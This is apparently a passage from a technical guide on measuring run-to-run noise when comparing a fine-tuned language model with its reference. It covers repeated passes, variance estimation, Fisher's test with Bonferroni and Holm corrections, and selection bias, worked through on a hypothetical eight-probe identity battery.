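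A developer can check more cheaply whether a service has changed at all. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a method that searches for prompts on which the model is almost equally likely to give either of two outputs, since these are the most sensitive to small changes, then checks whether the mix of outputs changes later. Its reported cost is a thirtieth of that of alternative methods. The method can't show whether the success rates in a particular battery have changed, so a developer would still need to rerun the battery after detecting a change.

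If drift affects two models equally, a team comparing them can often avoid measuring it by running both the reference and the candidate in every session and interleaving their calls. For example, the team can send the name probe to the reference and then to the candidate, and reverse the order on the next pass. If a change in the service lowers both success rates by ten points, the difference between them stays the same. A team that instead compares today's candidate scores with last month's reference scores would mistake that ten-point drop for an effect of fine-tuning.

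Interleaving doesn't help when a fault affects only one of the models, which can happen if the provider runs them on different servers. Running several sessions on different days makes such a fault easier to spot, because it will probably affect only some of them. Sessions on a single afternoon offer less protection, because a fault can last for days, as two of Anthropic's bugs did.

Tschisgale and Wulff recommend spacing measurements evenly over at least a full week, with at least one set a day and several repeats in each set. Their own data give little reason to think that a short identity battery needs a whole week, but spreading the passes out requires no extra calls. A team that planned to run twenty passes of each model in one sitting can instead run four on each of five days.

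## Measuring the noise floor with repeated passes

A team can measure its battery's noise floor by running the unchanged reference model several times before looking at any candidate. Ten passes of the eight-probe battery behind the 7/8 and 5/8 scores require only eighty short answers. The team can use these answers to estimate each probe's success rate and how far apart two scores from the same model are likely to be.

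### The procedure

1. Freeze everything that could change an answer or its grade: the wording of the probes, the system prompt, the temperature, the limit on answer length, the model version and the grader. If the grader is a language model, freeze its instructions too. Decide in advance how to handle failed requests, because a server error isn't a wrong answer.
2. Run the reference model K times. Ask each probe in a fresh conversation, with a different random seed each time.
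3. Enter the grades in a table with one row for each probe and one column for each pass. Keep the answers so that someone can regrade them.
4. For each probe, divide the number of successes by K to estimate the success rate, and then estimate the within-probe variance.
5. Add up the within-probe variances. The sum estimates the variance of the number of successes in one pass.
6. Simulate many pairs of passes using the estimated rates. The noise floor is the smallest gap that no more than 5% of the pairs exceed.

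*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) shows how much a shared conversation could distort step 2. In the study, language models rated statements that appeared in simulated social media feeds. Differences between feeds explained 25.3% of the variance in the ratings, slightly more than differences between statements (24.3%). If a battery ran as one long chat, earlier answers could similarly influence several later grades, and the sum in step 5 would then be wrong.

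Step 4 needs a small correction. If p̂ is the share of successes in K passes, then:

estimated within-probe variance = K/(K − 1) × p̂(1 − p̂)

Without the factor K/(K − 1), the estimate would be too low on average, by 10% with ten passes and by 50% with two. Estimating the noise requires at least two passes, because with only one, p̂ is always 0 or 1 and the formula divides by zero.

### A worked table

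Suppose the team runs its reference model ten times and gets these hypothetical results, where 1 is a success and 0 is a failure.

| Probe | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Successes | Within-probe variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 (each) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.10 |
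| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 0.23 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.18 |
| Score out of 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 63 of 80 | 0.79 |

The variance of a single score is 0.79, so its standard deviation is about 0.89 successes. Probes 6 and 7 contribute almost two-thirds of the variance, and the first four probes contribute none.

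To simulate a pass, a script draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each probe and counts a success if the number is below the estimated rate. Two simulated passes get the same score 33% of the time. They differ by two or more successes 20% of the time, and by three or more 3% of the time. The noise floor for single passes is therefore two successes, and the gap between 7/8 and 5/8 doesn't exceed it. The reference model produced both scores in its ten passes.

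This simulation treats the estimated rates as exact. Two more cautious versions produce larger gaps.

| How the simulation treats the success rates | Gap of two or more | Gap of three or more | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 20% | 3% | 2 |
| With step 4's correction to the variances | 23% | 4% | 2 |
| As uncertain, with a uniform prior on each | 28% | 7% | 3 |

In the last row, the script draws a new success rate for every probe before each simulated pair, using the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for a single rate. A probe that succeeded ten times out of ten then has an average rate of 0.92 rather than 1, so the first four probes can fail too. This average is probably too pessimistic, but ten passes aren't enough to rule it out. The team can safely treat a gap of two as noise and should regard a gap of three as borderline.

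Averaging over several passes lowers the floor. If each model gets k passes, the floor for the difference between their average scores is roughly 1.96 × √(2 × 0.79/k), assuming the models are equally variable. This is 1.1 successes with five passes each, 0.8 with ten and 0.55 with twenty. A difference between averages of 7 and 5 out of 8 would then be far above the floor. Repeating only the reference model helps much less. With ten passes of the reference and one of the candidate, the floor is still about 1.8.

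### Why the totals alone are a poor guide

A team could skip the table and calculate the variance of the ten scores directly. Here that gives 0.90, which is close to 0.79, but the agreement is partly luck. Passes 2 and 7 both scored 6/8 even though their grades differed on probes 6 and 7, because a gain on one probe cancelled a loss on the other.

Wang compares two ways to estimate run-to-run variance, using a simulated test of 100 questions that is run five times, with a success rate of 0.5 on each question. The first uses the spread of the five totals. The second takes the variance of the five grades on each question and combines these variances. Over 10,000 simulations, both estimates are right on average, but the first has about 500 times the variance of the second.

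The advantage is smaller for a short battery. If all n probes have a success rate of 0.5, the ratio is nK − K + 1, which is 496 in Wang's example. With eight probes and five passes, it is 36, so the estimate from the totals has a standard error six times as large. With ten passes, the ratio is 71.

A rate of 0.5 also makes the comparison look better than it usually would. The curve p(1 − p) is flat at its peak, so a team that wrongly estimates the rate as 0.4 still gets a variance of 0.24 instead of 0.25. For a battery whose true rates match the worked table, the ratio with ten passes is only about 5.5. The standard error is 0.13 successes squared when the team adds up the probes' variances and 0.31 when it uses the totals. That is still a large gain in precision without extra answers, since the totals would need about fifty passes to match it.

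### When answers move together

Adding up the variances is valid only if the grades within a pass are independent, which fresh conversations alone don't guarantee.

Suppose the true rates of probes 5 to 8 average 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, but all four are 0.1 higher in half of the passes and 0.1 lower in the other half. Each probe's overall success rate is the same as before, so the within-probe variances still sum to 0.71. But the variance of the score is 0.83, because the probes tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians use the term *overdispersion* for variation beyond what independent grades would produce.

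Buran and Čadek found overdispersion in AI agents' results. Ignoring it hardly affected the agents' ranking but made the uncertainty look much too small. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI tools can rediscover known software vulnerabilities, also reports overdispersion. A statistical model that allowed repeated runs to be correlated predicted the results much better than one that didn't.

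Neither result proves that one run affected another, because both analyses assume a single ability figure for each system. The probe-by-pass table avoids this problem by giving each probe its own rate.

The table also allows a rough check for dependence between probes. Grades that move together raise the variance of the totals but not the sum of the within-probe variances. If the first is much larger than the second, something is probably affecting several probes at once. In the worked table, the ratio is 0.90/0.79, or about 1.1. With ten passes, chance can easily push the ratio to 1.5 and occasionally almost to 2, so the check will only catch strong dependence.

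Repeated passes within one session can't detect a change that lasts for the whole session. If the service is in an unusual state while all ten passes run, the table reflects only that state, and the noise floor may be too low for comparisons between days. Interleaving sessions of the two models avoids most of this problem.

Caching is another possible problem. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the things that would violate its assumption of independent runs. If a provider stores the answer to a prompt and returns it each time that prompt is repeated, ten passes contain only one real answer per probe. Long answers that match word for word at temperature 1 are a warning sign.

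### How many passes are enough

A team needs more passes to estimate the success rate of a single probe than to estimate the noise floor for the whole battery.

| Passes | Standard error of a success rate near 0.5 | Lower bound after unbroken success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.86 |

The last column gives a one-sided 95% lower bound on each probe's success rate. A probe with a success rate of 0.74 has a 5% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. Raising the lower bound to 0.95 would take 59 successes in a row. Pooling the four perfect probes in the worked table gives forty straight successes and a lower bound of about 0.93, but this assumes that none of the four is weaker than the others.

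The battery's variance settles down sooner. If the true rates match the worked table, the true variance is 0.71, and its estimate has these standard errors:

| Passes | Standard error of the estimated variance |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.09 |

Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of only two or three runs, but they had 99 programming problems, so estimation errors on individual problems largely averaged out. With two passes of eight probes, the variance estimate can only be a multiple of 0.5. If the true variance is 0.71, the estimate would be 0 about 16% of the time and 1.5 or more about 12% of the time.

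Statistical modelling can extract more information from a few runs. The method in *Few Trials, Many Metrics* estimates how success rates are distributed across the tasks in a test. It then predicts, from five trials per task, how a system would do over sixty attempts, including its chance of succeeding every time. Its errors were 2 to 10 times smaller than those from plugging in the raw success rates. However, on a mathematics test with 30 tasks, its 95% intervals were still 25 to 30 percentage points wide. Eight probes would give an even poorer estimate of the distribution, and the method also assumes that attempts are independent.

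Ten passes are a reasonable default for measuring the noise floor of a short battery, because they take little compute and give a usable estimate of the variance. A team making a claim about one probe should plan for at least twenty passes, and many more if the claim is that the model almost never fails.

### These eight probes, or others like them

So far, the noise floor applies only to these eight probes. A claim about the model's behaviour on similar questions also has to allow for question-sampling noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, extends the law of total variance to repeated answers. If a test has n questions, drawn at random from a very large pool, with K answers each, then:

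variance of the average score = (variance of success rates across questions + average within-probe variance/K)/n

Repetition divides only the second term by K. In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the first term is 1/12 and the second is 1/6 when K is 1. Asking each question twice reduces the total variance by a third, four times by half, and six times by five-ninths. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

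In the worked table, the average within-probe variance is 0.79/8, or about 0.099. The estimated success rates have a variance of 0.090 across probes, but part of that is chance, because ten passes don't measure each rate exactly. Subtracting that part, 0.099/10, leaves 0.080. The correction is small here but can be essential when comparing models. Wang estimated how much the difference between two models varied across maths questions, using five answers per question. Without the correction, the errors were about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

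The team can now calculate a standard error for each kind of claim, in percentage points of the average score.

| Passes | Claim about these eight probes | Claim about the wider pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1 | 14.9 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 11.2 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 10.6 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 10.3 |
| No limit | 0 | 10.0 |

Ten passes cut the first standard error by more than two-thirds but the second by less than a third, and further passes barely lower the second. The figures for the wider pool are rough because eight probes are too few to estimate its spread well and are not a random sample of it. These figures may also be too low if some probes are variants of one question. Miller found that allowing for related questions more than tripled the standard error on one reading test.

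Both columns would be wrong if the team treated its 80 grades as 80 independent answers, which is a common shortcut. With 63 successes, the binomial formula gives a standard error of 4.6 points. That is too large for a claim about these eight probes, because it counts stable differences between probes as noise. It is far too small for a claim about the wider pool, because ten answers to one probe carry less information about the pool than one answer to each of ten probes. Zhou and colleagues measured the same error on their programming problems. For a typical model, the pooled interval was about twice the correct width for the fixed set and about half the correct width for new problems.

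The same experiment shows that repetition can add little when most results are stable. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each problem, using temperature 0.3 for most models. On average, about 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs. For claims about new problems, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. In the worked table, where the variances are more evenly balanced, it would narrow the interval by 33%.

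Wang appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that within-question variance is usually larger than question-sampling noise, but this finding concerns the difference between two models on the same questions. The same questions tend to be hard for similar models, so subtracting one score from the other largely cancels the effect of difficulty but leaves the random variation in the models' answers.

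On SWE-bench Verified, Wang compared two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and found that the standard error from question sampling was only a sixth of that from within-question noise. Averaging 36 answers per question would reduce the total standard error to about a quarter. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, an unpaired comparison with one answer per question needs a gap of about 11 points to reach significance. Pairing the results by question and averaging many answers lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

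Repeated passes should therefore be most useful when a fine-tuning team compares a reference model with a closely related candidate, as it usually wants to do. But Wang measured only tests with correct answers, and behavioural fine-tuning may not follow the same pattern. If fine-tuning changes two identity probes completely and leaves six alone, the measured difference between the models depends heavily on which probes the team chose.

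Lowering the temperature doesn't remove question-sampling noise either. In Miller's true-or-false example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0, every rate above 0.5 becomes 1 and every other rate becomes 0. The within-question variance disappears, but the variance across questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang found a similar trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Within-question noise was larger at temperature 0.8 and question-sampling noise was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

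Miller suggests a better way to remove within-probe variance than repeated sampling. When one token decides the grade and the provider reveals token probabilities, the team can read off the probability of the correct token. This could work for "Are you Claude?" if the prompt asks for only yes or no, but that instruction changes the probe and may change the success rate.

When a team wants to make the wider claim, it has to choose between more passes and more probes. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of passes on a fixed budget:

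best number of passes = √[(within-probe variance/variance across probes) × (cost of a new probe/cost of one answer)]

For the worked table, the ratio of the variances is about 1.2. If writing and checking a new probe takes as much effort as 100 graded answers, the best number of passes is 11. If it takes only as much as ten, the best number is between three and four, and the team should put the remaining effort into new probes. The formula assumes every probe takes the same effort, so it is only a guide.

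### What repetition can't reduce

Repeated passes keep the wording and the grader fixed, so they can't show how much the result depends on either. A poorly chosen phrase appears in every pass, and averaging over more passes makes the estimate more precise without removing the phrase's effect.

*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) had models sort statements about values and examined the structure of the resulting profiles. Estimates of that structure were fairly stable with three repeats. But when the researchers paraphrased the prompt for GPT-5.1, the average profiles from different wordings had a rank correlation of 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A team that repeated one wording could have obtained a stable profile that another wording would have largely rearranged.

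The choice of grader can matter just as much. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three language models judge whether 141 answers to safety prompts were safe. Each grader used five wordings of its instructions and three temperatures, and repeated every judgment eight times. Disagreement between graders about particular answers accounted for 44% of the variance, compared with 4% for the wording of the instructions.

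Messing then estimated how different designs would perform. Moving from one grader and one wording to three of each, with no repeats, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using all five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only a further 3%, at 120 times the original cost. This suggests that adding a second and third grader would help more than asking the same one again. It doesn't mean that a team should stop collecting new answers from the tested model, because the repeats only regrade stored answers.

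Wording can matter more for an average than its share of the variance in a single answer suggests. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a general knowledge test, differences between questions made up 43.4% of that variance and prompt wording only 0.5%. Averaging over 200 questions shrinks the question share to 43.4/200, or about 0.2%, but the wording share stays at 0.5% because an unhelpful wording lowers the score on many questions together. Messing compared ways of allocating the same number of calls and found that using as many questions as possible, and then several wordings, halved the error compared with standard single-prompt testing. Asking each question three times in one wording wasted two-thirds of the calls.

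The same trade-off applies to a single probe. Suppose its success rate varies between equally good wordings with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the within-probe variance averages 0.2 across wordings. A team can collect only ten answers and wants to estimate the average success rate across all such wordings.

| Design | Variance from wording | Variance from sampling | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
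| One wording, ten answers | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Five wordings, two answers each | 0.008 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Ten wordings, one answer each | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

Ten wordings with one answer each give the most precise average, but they can't separate the variance between wordings from the variance between repeated answers to the same wording. Five wordings with two answers each are nearly as precise and allow a rough estimate of both. These numbers are invented, and a probe that is less sensitive to wording would gain less from using more wordings.

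There is little direct evidence for a general rule. An earlier version of *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) projected how best to divide a budget of queries, but the revised version withdraws that analysis. The projection had no uncertainty intervals and relied on three repeated prompts that weren't paraphrases, since they asked for different things, such as a description and a recommendation. The remaining results also show how fragile such estimates can be. Query language accounted for 26% of the variance in sentiment scores across eight languages, but only 5% without English.

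A team can instead measure sensitivity to wording on its own reference model. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) proposes running one model on many versions of a test that preserve its meaning, 100 in the paper's experiments. The method then looks for the smallest number of versions whose average is, by default, within one percentage point of the average of all versions at least 90% of the time. This number varied between models and between tests, so a figure from someone else's benchmark won't transfer to a behavioural battery. One point is also an unrealistic target for eight probes, and a team might reasonably accept five or ten points.

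Once the team has chosen its wordings, it should give the same ones to the reference model and the candidate. It can give each wording its own row in the table, but it should group the rows by probe when it estimates question-sampling noise. Otherwise, five ways of asking for the model's name would count as five independent questions.

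## Testing differences on single probes

An explanation of why two models differ on particular probes can sound plausible without being right, because a team could explain almost any other pair of probes equally well. Suppose a reference model scores 7/8, failing only probe 8, and a candidate scores 5/8, failing probes 4, 7 and 8. If probe 4 asks who made the model and probe 7 asks whether it is sure, a team might conclude that the fine-tuning examples mentioned the maker too rarely and left the model less confident.

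Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations on new answers in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They had a language model read answers from two versions of a model and describe how the versions differed. Another language model then tried to use each description to tell which version had written a new set of answers. When the newer version had been trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 descriptions of differences on personality prompts passed this test. When the newer version had instead received ten factual edits, an average of 41 out of 135 passed. A failed description doesn't prove that two versions are identical, but a description that merely fits the observed answers is weak evidence of a difference.

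### Ten passes from each model

The team now runs the candidate ten times, as it did the reference. The candidate's results are also invented.

| Probe | Reference successes | Candidate successes | Fisher's p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 (each) | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 0.0007 |
| 5 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 6 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Average score out of 8 | 6.3 | 5.5 | |

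The candidate's within-probe variances add up to 0.92, compared with 0.79 for the reference. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is √[(0.79 + 0.92)/10], or 0.41. The observed difference of 0.8 is 1.93 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.053, so a team that kept only the totals would report no significant change.

On probe 4, one model succeeded ten times and the other twice, with ten answers each. Only 90 of the 125,970 ways to choose twelve successes from twenty answers give a split this uneven, so Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.0007. The test suits this comparison better than it suited the single-pass totals, because a model's answers to the same probe share a success rate.

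Probe 4 accounts for the whole gap between the totals, because each model has 53 successes on the other seven probes. Those seven still add noise to the comparison, and about 90% of the variance in the difference between the averages comes from probes 5 to 8. Comparing totals can also miss a change altogether. If the candidate had succeeded on probe 8 all ten times, its average would have been 6.2, almost the same as the reference's 6.3, despite large changes on two probes.

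The result for probe 7 is much less clear. Combining the Wilson intervals for the two success rates gives a 95% interval for the change that runs from a fall of 53 percentage points to a rise of 20. The team can't conclude that performance on probe 7 fell or that it stayed the same. For probe 4, the interval runs from a fall of 94 points to a fall of 38.

A team that compares a single pass from each model can pick out the wrong probe. Suppose the models' success rates differ only on probe 4, where the reference's rate is 1 and the candidate's is 0.2, and both models have rates of 0.9, 0.75, 0.4 and 0.25 on probes 5 to 8. The reference then succeeds and the candidate fails on probe 4 in 80% of comparisons, but the same result occurs on at least one unchanged probe in 54% of comparisons. In 11%, the candidate looks worse only on unchanged probes, so any explanation the team gives will concern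 the wrong probes.

### Correcting for eight tests

If a team tested eight probes, and the tests were independent and each had a false alarm rate of exactly 5%, the team would have a 34% chance of at least one false alarm.

On small samples, Fisher's test gives false alarms less than 5% of the time because the number of successes must be a whole number. With ten passes from each model, an unchanged probe with a success rate of 0.5 reaches p < 0.05 only 1.3% of the time. Even if all eight probes were like this, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 10%. That chance rises with more passes, as the rate for each test approaches 5%, and with longer batteries.

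The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With eight probes, a p-value must be below 0.05/8, or 0.00625. Probe 4 easily passes. The Holm method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next smallest with 0.05/7, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. It keeps the same overall limit on false alarms and never finds fewer changes than Bonferroni, whose main advantage is that it's easier to explain.

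Correcting for multiple comparisons can raise p-values substantially when a study runs many tests. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 rejected 15 of 20 flawed problems with one prompt and 18 of 20 with another. The difference was not significant even before correction (p = 0.38), and a Holm correction for 40 tests raised the p-value to 1.

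For batteries with dozens of probes, teams may prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the probes it flags. Pope and colleagues used it with a limit of 5%. The method finds more real changes than Holm, but teams have to accept that some flagged changes may be false.

A probe that the team names in advance doesn't need a correction. If the fine-tuning data concerned the model's maker, the team could record probe 4 as its main test before running anything, and treat the other seven as exploratory. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) follows this approach in a study of four models. It uses a threshold of 0.0125 for its four main Fisher tests, labels further comparisons between individual models as exploratory, and leaves them uncorrected.

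A team with several candidates makes even more comparisons. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) compares six models and a group of people on 30 tasks, using Fisher's test for 22 of them. For each task, it first tests whether the seven groups differ, and it compares pairs only if it finds a difference. It applies the Holm correction at both stages.

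### How many passes a single probe needs

The clearest possible change is a complete reversal, in which the reference always succeeds and the candidate always fails. With three passes from each model, this gives p = 0.1. With four it gives p = 0.029, so a significant result on a probe chosen in advance needs at least four passes from each model. Meeting the Bonferroni threshold for eight probes requires six, because five give p = 0.0079 and six give p = 0.0022.

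Most real changes are smaller. A standard formula estimates how many passes each model needs for an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂, where p̄ is the average of the two rates:

passes ≈ [z√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z is 1.96 for a probe named in advance and 2.73 after a Bonferroni correction for eight probes. For a fall from 0.9 to 0.5, the formula gives about 20 passes with the first value and about 32 with the second.

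These figures are slightly too low for Fisher's test because the formula uses the normal approximation. The table gives the exact chance that the test detects this fall.

| Passes per model | Probe named in advance | One of eight, with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 8% |
| 20 | 74% | 41% |
| 32 | 93% | 75% |

Reaching 80% power takes 23 passes for a probe named in advance and about 36 with the correction. Ten passes would detect a drop like the one on probe 4 (from 1 to 0.2) 88% of the time, even after correction. But they would usually miss a fall from 0.9 to 0.5, which would matter a great deal to users.

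Detecting a difference takes fewer runs when scores are averaged over many tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that nine runs per agent are enough to detect a gain of two percentage points on their 500 coding tasks with 80% power. Detecting a drop of 40 percentage points on a single probe takes more than twice as many runs.

### What ten answers per question can show

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) compared model versions question by question on a much larger scale. He took 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and asked each one ten times at temperature 0.7. He compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, all small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

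To decide which questions had changed, he borrowed the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology, where therapists use it to judge whether a patient has changed by more than measurement error would explain. Cacioli treated each question as a patient and the ten answers as repeated measurements:

index = (new success rate − old success rate) / standard error of the difference

A question counts as reliably changed if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. To get the standard error, Cacioli split each question's ten answers into halves many times and measured how closely the halves agreed across all 2,000 questions. This gave a single standard error of 0.085 for the Llama pair, so any success rate that changed by more than 0.167 counted as reliably changed.

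Cacioli also compared these results with the usual approach of asking each question once at temperature 0 (greedy decoding). For the Llama pair, greedy answers changed on 329 questions, and the index classified 83 of those changes (25%) as within noise. The abstract describes this figure as 25% of unchanged questions, but it is 25% of the questions where the greedy answer changed. Greedy decoding wrongly flagged only about 5% of the questions without a reliable change. Of the 425 questions that the index classified as changed, the greedy answer stayed the same on 179 (42%).

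Both percentages depend on the index being right, but its single standard error is far too small for questions with intermediate success rates. Many questions in the test always succeed or always fail, so their answers contain almost no noise, and including them in the average lowers the standard error. With ten answers each, a change from 7/10 to 5/10 exceeds the threshold of 0.167, but Fisher's test gives p = 0.65. If a question's success rate stays at exactly 0.5, two sets of ten answers differ by two or more successes about half the time. The index would therefore classify about half of such questions as reliably changed even though their success rates had stayed the same.

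Cacioli acknowledges that using one standard error for all questions is a simplification. He reports that even more questions counted as changed when he calculated separate standard errors by difficulty, which suggests that the main analysis is conservative. That answers a concern about the total number of changes, but not about questions of medium difficulty. Separate errors should raise the threshold for those questions and lower it for very easy and very hard ones. If more questions are at the extremes, the total can rise even as many changes among medium-difficulty questions disappear.

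*DecoyCount* (2026), a test of counting in images, illustrates the same problem with pooled estimates. Its run-to-run standard deviation averages 0.70 percentage points, so two single runs must differ by 1.93 points to be distinguishable. But it ranges from 0.19 points for GPT-6 Astra in one condition to 2.47 for Kimi K3 in another. By the same formula, two runs in the noisiest case would have to differ by almost 7 points. *DecoyCount* pools the standard deviations because three repeats per case give only a rough estimate of each. Even so, they probably differ too much between models to ignore.

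Cacioli's check against chance doesn't resolve the issue. He shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and reports that 95% of the shuffles gave no more than 229 improvements for Llama and 299 for Qwen. Coin tosses would give almost exactly the same limits if the number of changed questions were fixed at 426 for Llama and 560 for Qwen, and only the direction of each change were random. This suggests that the shuffles tested whether improvements outnumbered deteriorations, not how many changes noise would produce. The paper's counts for Llama are also inconsistent, with 426 changes among all 2,000 questions (21.3%) but 591 among the 952 that remained after exclusions.

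The Qwen results are more convincing. Qwen 3 improved on 306 questions and got worse on 254, while its overall accuracy rose by only 2.8 points. Half of these changes shifted the success rate by at least 0.9, such as from 0/10 to 9/10, which Fisher's test would also detect easily. This pair therefore supports Cacioli's main point that a small gain in the total can conceal large changes in both directions. The rate at which greedy answers mislead is much less certain, because some of the 179 changes they supposedly missed may have been noise.

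Cacioli recommends at least three samples per question, since three were enough to give a reliability of 0.90. But that figure is high mostly because the questions differ so much. Three answers are enough to distinguish easy questions from hard ones, but not to establish that a particular question changed, because even 3/3 against 0/3 isn't significant.

### Why selected differences shrink

A team that picks out probes because their scores differed between the reference and the candidate will usually overestimate the size of the change. Some of those probes were picked partly because the reference happened to score high or the candidate happened to score low, which is unlikely to recur in a new run. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

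In the eight-probe example, after a single pass, any probe where the reference succeeds and the candidate fails appears to have dropped by 100 percentage points. With the success rates assumed above, the true drop on such probes averages about 43 points. The true drop is 80 points for probe 4 and zero for the others.

Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, measured this effect in real data by reanalysing a benchmark that runs coding agents with and without *skills*, folders of instructions that an agent can load for a task. The average success rate rose from 30% to 49% with skills, but some agents seemed to do worse on some tasks. Other researchers had begun to use such losses to decide when to remove a skill, although each figure was based on at most three runs per condition.

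Zhang and Long set aside one run with the skill and one without for every combination of agent and task, then used the remaining runs to pick out the combinations where the skill seemed to hurt. Those combinations showed an average loss of 56.2 points in the runs used to pick them, but only 9.9 points in the runs set aside (95% interval 2.7 to 16.8). Since the interval excludes zero, there was probably some real loss among the selected combinations, but far less than first appeared.

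They found no task with a significant loss. Of the 83 tasks, 17 had lower average scores with skills, but the smallest p-value among them was 0.15 even before correction. A test with three runs per condition can detect only large losses, so skills may still do harm on some tasks. Zhang and Long estimate that, with 18 agents and three runs each, the true average loss on a task would have to exceed about 24 points to be detected 80% of the time. With ten runs each, the threshold falls to about 13 points.

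The same mistake can make a bad decision rule look good. Zhang and Long tested a rule that loads a skill only if the agent succeeds less than 80% of the time without it. On the recorded runs, the rule appeared to improve the average score by 2.9 points over always loading skills. When they shuffled the labels so that skills could have no effect, the rule still appeared to gain 4.5 points. On runs not used in the decision, the gain was 0.1 points. The apparent gains came from lucky runs, which were used both to make the rule's choices and to score them.

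Picking the best of several candidates creates a similar bias. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) repeatedly split the tasks in SWE-bench Verified into halves and used one half to choose the leading model. On average, the winner scored about two points higher on that half than on the other. A team that fine-tunes five versions of a model and keeps the one with the best battery score should expect that score to fall when it runs the battery again.

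The remedy is to test the selected probes only on new passes. Combining these with the passes that led to the selection isn't enough, because the result still includes the luck that got the probes selected. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports two differences between model versions that rested on a single run of the older models. The researchers therefore planned a second collection before making its first call, and ran both versions again about a day later.

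In that second collection, Claude Opus 5's result dropped by more than the spread between its three earlier runs, in which it had rejected 23, 26 and 29 of 30 flawed problems. The paper concludes that either the hosted model had changed or its run-to-run variation was larger than three runs had shown. Fresh passes remove the bias from selection, but they can't rule out drift unless the team interleaves them with fresh passes of the reference.

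In the worked example, the Bonferroni correction accounts for the search through eight probes, so the evidence that probe 4 changed is sound. The estimated fall of 80 points may still be slightly too large, because the team chose probe 4 for having the biggest difference. If the exact size matters, the team should estimate it from fresh passes.

### One pass or many

The best argument for single passes is that they leave more budget for other things. Zhou and colleagues show that if new questions cost nothing to write, asking each one once gives the most precise estimate of general performance.

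However, Zhou and colleagues consider the decisive reason to repeat runs on their benchmark to be estimating run-to-run noise, not improving precision. Even two runs provide only a limited check. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) ran the same models twice and found that 5.37% of the results changed, with the number of changes ranging from none for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 32 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The paper notes that two runs can't show whether this was ordinary variation or a temporary fault during one of them.

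A team can combine the two approaches by screening the whole battery with a few passes and then spending the rest of its budget on the probes where the candidate did worse. The table compares three ways to use 160 answers, the number in the worked example. It assumes that one probe really got worse and that the unstable but unchanged probes have the success rates given earlier. In the combined approach, the team uses only fresh passes for the final test and corrects for the number of probes it follows up.

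| Design | Chance of detecting a fall from 1 to 0.2 | Chance of detecting a fall from 0.9 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten passes of all eight probes | 88% | 8% |
| One screening pass, then fresh passes of flagged probes | 80% | about 40% |
| Three screening passes, then fresh passes of flagged probes | 99% | just over 50% |

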